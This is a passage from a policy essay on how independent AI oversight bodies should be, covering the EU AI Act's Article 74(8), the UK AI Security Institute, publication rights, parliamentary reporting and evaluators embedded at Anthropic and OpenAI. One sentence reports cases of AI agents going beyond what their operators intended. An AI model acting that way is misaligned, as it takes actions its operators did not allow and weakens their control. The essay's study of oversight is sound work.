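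Article 74(8) sets a much higher standard for high-risk AI systems used in police work, migration and border control, courts and elections, including systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Each country must give supervision of these systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions as the authority that oversees police data. Those conditions closely resemble the GDPR's rules on instructions, terms and dismissal.

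EU legislators therefore required strong independence where the state is most likely to be under investigation, and accepted less independence for oversight of ordinary companies. This fits the argument for independence better than a single standard would.

The stricter rule has three limits. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. Countries may decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies, as they can under the GDPR. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so journalists, who exposed most of the European data scandals, will find it harder to spot problems. The independent authority can see that part, and its cleared staff can inspect the technical files.

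These provisions are too new to have an enforcement record. The first useful evidence would come from comparing countries that give the task to an established data protection authority with countries that create a new body for it.

### Enforcement by a body that only tests

An AI safety institute cannot enforce anything in the legal sense, since no law defines what it would be a violation for a model to do. The nearest it comes to enforcement is a series of choices:

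1. It decides which models to test and what to look for.
2. It decides how serious a result is.
3. It tells the developer and may recommend a fix.
4. It warns ministers or other agencies.
5. It publishes the result, with or without the model's name.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Fixing them may protect more people than a fine would. But if a developer rejects its advice, the institute can only tell someone with more power, as oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* against the view that the institute already protects the public.

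An executive can influence each of the five choices without giving an order. A researcher who knows that a minister is about to announce a partnership with a developer might describe a flaw as "moderate" rather than "severe", or postpone the test until after the announcement. Such prior compliance would be even harder to detect than in data protection, because there is often no complainant to ask what happened to the case.

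An institute's decisions about whether to publish its findings are the easiest of its choices to measure. Suppose it finds serious flaws in eight models from companies that work with its government and in eight models from other companies. If it publishes its findings on two models in the first group and six in the second, its publication rates are 25 and 75 percent. The difference would not prove favouritism, but the institute would need to explain it.

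A Western institute's public findings will tend to look harsher on Chinese companies, even if it treats everyone fairly in private, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model and publish the results without asking, whereas companies can attach conditions to tests of models they have not released. In September 2025 the US centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be correct, but the centre answers to that secretary and had every reason to publish them. Its decisions about American models whose flaws would embarrass the administration would be better evidence of its independence.

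### Ministries that use AI and companies they depend on

For an AI safety institute, state actors are mainly the ministries and agencies that buy or use AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that scan faces in public without consent. The committee found many regulators but no single body that coordinates them.

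The UK institute does not oversee these uses. In 2025 ministers excluded bias from its focus, though bias is the main complaint about the profiling of prisoners. Making the institute as independent as a court would not give it a mandate to examine the prison service. Singapore's data protection regulator similarly has no mandate to examine ministries.

The institute is closer to another use of AI by the state, cyber defence. The government has run two pilots that use frontier models, the most capable available, to protect its own systems. The Cabinet Office says they helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and it plans to expand the programme. If the institute found that one of these models was unsafe to deploy, its warning could disrupt a project that its own department is promoting.

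The institute can also be a state actor itself. In September 2026 the AI minister told parliament about cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one that the institute had reported (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). When a testing body has an accident, someone else should investigate it. At present that would be the executive or a regulator with a narrower task, such as data protection.

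Allied actors are the developers whose money, products or goodwill the government wants. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed a similar one with OpenAI that July. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Agreements like these can give testers better access, but they also mean that a bad test result could damage a relationship ministers value.

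Personal ties create a similar problem. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a senior job at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute develop a research programme with it. The institute would then be working with a body whose chair works for a company the institute tests.

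Governments can also be hostile to a developer. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its limits on their use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A testing body under such a government might face pressure to find more faults in that company's models than in its competitors'.

### The case for staying inside government

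In Computer Weekly, the AI minister praised the UK institute for "building scientific capability inside government". Being inside government gives the institute four advantages over a more independent body.

To test whether a model helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, an institute has to know what the builder would need, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The institute therefore needs security clearances, but it does not have to take orders from a minister. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, for example, is a senior judge who examines the intelligence agencies' secret surveillance with a staff of inspectors and is independent of the government.

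Companies cooperate with an institute partly because it cannot punish them. If a developer knows that a test result could lead to a fine, its lawyers may let testers see only what the law requires. This is a strong argument against letting the institute impose fines, but only a weak one against independence, because a minister's control does not make the institute any less threatening to a company.

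Speed matters more in AI safety than in data protection because the models change within months. Narayan told parliament that, by the institute's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had exceeded that trend. An institute inside government can brief the Prime Minister in a day, as the institute's directors did in November. A separate authority that has to consult a board and publish a formal opinion might not report on a model until its developer has replaced it.

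The last advantage, influence, is the hardest to preserve outside government. Ministers may trust advisers less, and so listen to them less, if those advisers can criticise them in public. But an institute that keeps its influence by avoiding criticism would be useless when ministers most need to hear it. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because they see only the advice that the government or the institute chooses to release.

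### A statute with removal protection

The UK government promised to place the institute on a "statutory footing" to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By October 2026 the government had introduced no law on frontier AI, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). It had given itself powers to regulate AI safety, mainly illegal AI-generated content, through a law on crime and policing, but had not used them.

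The promised statute might have done little to make the institute independent, because a law can create an institute and still let a minister appoint its head, direct its research and approve its publications. The campaign group ControlAI proposed to turn the institute into "an independent AI regulator" under the science and technology ministry. A regulator under a ministry could hardly count as independent under the European case law on data protection, unless the law gave the ministry no control over its decisions or staff and no access to its information.

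A statute would make a difference only if it fixed the director's term and limited the grounds for dismissal. It should also define the institute's purpose, so that ministers could not drop a subject such as bias by renaming the institute. Hanretty and Koop's work on other regulators suggests that such protections increase actual independence only modestly. In the US, protection from dismissal may be impossible for a body with enforcement powers, since *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President fire the heads of agencies that enforce the law. It is less clear whether the ruling also applies to a body that only tests and advises.

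The National Transportation Safety Board is a US precedent for separating a body without enforcement powers from its parent department. The board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine an airline. Congress took it out of the transport department in 1974 because it might have to criticise that department. The same reasoning applies to any body whose only power comes from people believing its findings. Unlike an enforcer, a testing body cannot fall back on fines if people distrust it.

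### A right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish would probably help an AI safety institute more than protecting its director from dismissal. A minister who must approve each report can block an unwelcome one even without the power to dismiss the director. If the institute must publish, the minister can punish the director only after the report is public.

The right needs limits because some results are dangerous. A report that explains how to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon would help readers get those instructions. Trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws also need protection, at least for a time.

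A workable law might let the developer and the security services object to passages within 30 days. A judge or another outsider with a security clearance would rule on the objections. The institute would publish everything else, with a note on how much was withheld and why. A minister could delay the dangerous details but could not suppress the conclusion that a model was unsafe. The deadline matters because a six-month delay can make a report about a fast-changing product useless.

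### Reporting to parliament

At present the minister decides much of what parliament hears about the UK institute's work. Narayan reported its results in a statement in September. The institute also gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It shared a panel with senior officials. Under long-standing British rules, civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their ministers, so a director who disagreed with the minister could not easily say so.

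A duty to report directly to parliament would change that with little extra work. The committee could question the director once a year without a minister's permission and hold closed sessions about secret results. Direct reporting is one of the common items on Greenleaf's list.

The weakness of a parliamentary committee is that the governing party usually has the majority. In Hungary, that majority blocked a deeper inquiry into the Pegasus spyware. The British committee has so far been more critical, although the governing party holds most of its seats. Its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, questioned his own party's Prime Minister about AI in November.

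### A separate enforcer

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of legal powers to test models, of mandatory incident reports and of any power to stop a release. The committee values the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

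Parliament could fill these gaps by giving the powers to the institute or to a new body. A new body would let the institute stay on friendly terms with companies, because the institute would pass on its findings and the new body would decide whether to order a change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed, and mentions interim powers for ministers as one possibility.

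Giving ministers the power first would create the conflict of interest that independence is meant to avoid. A minister might have to stop a model that the government's cyber defence relies on and whose developer has promised to build data centres in the country. Ministers would also find it hard to hand the power over later, once they had used it to obtain concessions from developers.

Separating testing from enforcement may not keep the tester on as good terms with companies as supporters hope. If the tester's findings regularly lead to orders, companies will soon treat it as part of the enforcer. A rule that sends only the most serious results to the enforcer would reduce this problem.

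The committee also holds that the government, accountable to parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. This democratic objection to independence is stronger for AI than for data protection, because there is still no agreement on how much danger from a model is too much. Parliament and ministers could set the limits, and an independent enforcer could decide whether a given model exceeds them, which would keep politicians out of decisions about individual companies.

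### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Another option is oversight without government involvement. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside organisations work inside their companies and publish their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares its evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. OpenAI described its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

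| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

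METR's terms at Anthropic look somewhat better as written, because "narrow" redactions should cover less than everything a company considers confidential. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements cover more organisations, which makes it harder for the company to depend on one friendly evaluator, but the agreed scope may prevent each evaluator from examining a problem that nobody expected. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, though an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree.

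The effect of these rights depends on how the companies use them. On 30 November Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The redacted passages may have been legitimate secrets, but readers cannot check, and the company whose conduct is at issue decided what to remove. A neutral reviewer who saw both versions would solve this problem, as one would for a government institute.

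The evaluators are independent of ministers but depend on the developers for access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a finding without being asked, which is prior compliance with a company rather than a minister. The company can also end the arrangement more easily than a government can abolish an authority.

Burnham supports independent verification by experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The US executive wants something similar. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments follow a voluntary accord the companies signed with the President in September.

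Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. The accord has no legal force, and a company that dislikes an auditor's findings could presumably hire another. An audit would protect the public better if a law stated what the auditor must examine, who may dismiss the auditor and what the company must publish.

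Outside evaluators also cover only AI companies, and nobody has proposed embedding one of them, such as METR, in a police force or defence ministry. These evaluators can complement a public institute, but they cannot replace a body that oversees how the state uses AI.

### Where the comparison with data protection fails

Most of the evidence on independence comes from authorities that apply a law to past conduct. For example, a ministry that shared a database without legal grounds broke the law, and an official who denies this to please a minister is wrong. An AI safety institute, by contrast, estimates what a model might do in the future. Honest experts can disagree widely about such estimates, so political distortion is harder to recognise and harder for a court to correct.

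The executive is also the main user of an AI safety institute's work. The UK government created its institute largely to help ministers understand a technology they did not build, so the institute would lose much of its purpose if independence made ministers stop reading its reports. A data protection authority, by contrast, does not need a ministry's trust to serve citizens whose rights that ministry may have violated.

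The UK institute also has less power over the organisations it examines than a data protection authority, which can demand a ministry's files and enter its offices. The institute depends on the cooperation of a handful of foreign companies, and a foreign government may tell them not to cooperate. Protection from British ministers would not solve either problem, and legal powers to obtain models and information might help the institute more than a secure term for its directors.

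The comparison holds much better for AI that the state uses on its citizens, such as the systems in Article 74(8). A prisoner classified as dangerous by a program needs an impartial referee as much as a parent blacklisted by the Dutch tax administration does. Such a program may be too simple for an institute that tests frontier models. The UK's data protection regulator is better placed to examine it because the regulator already has powers over public bodies, though it has chosen to fine them only in the most serious cases.
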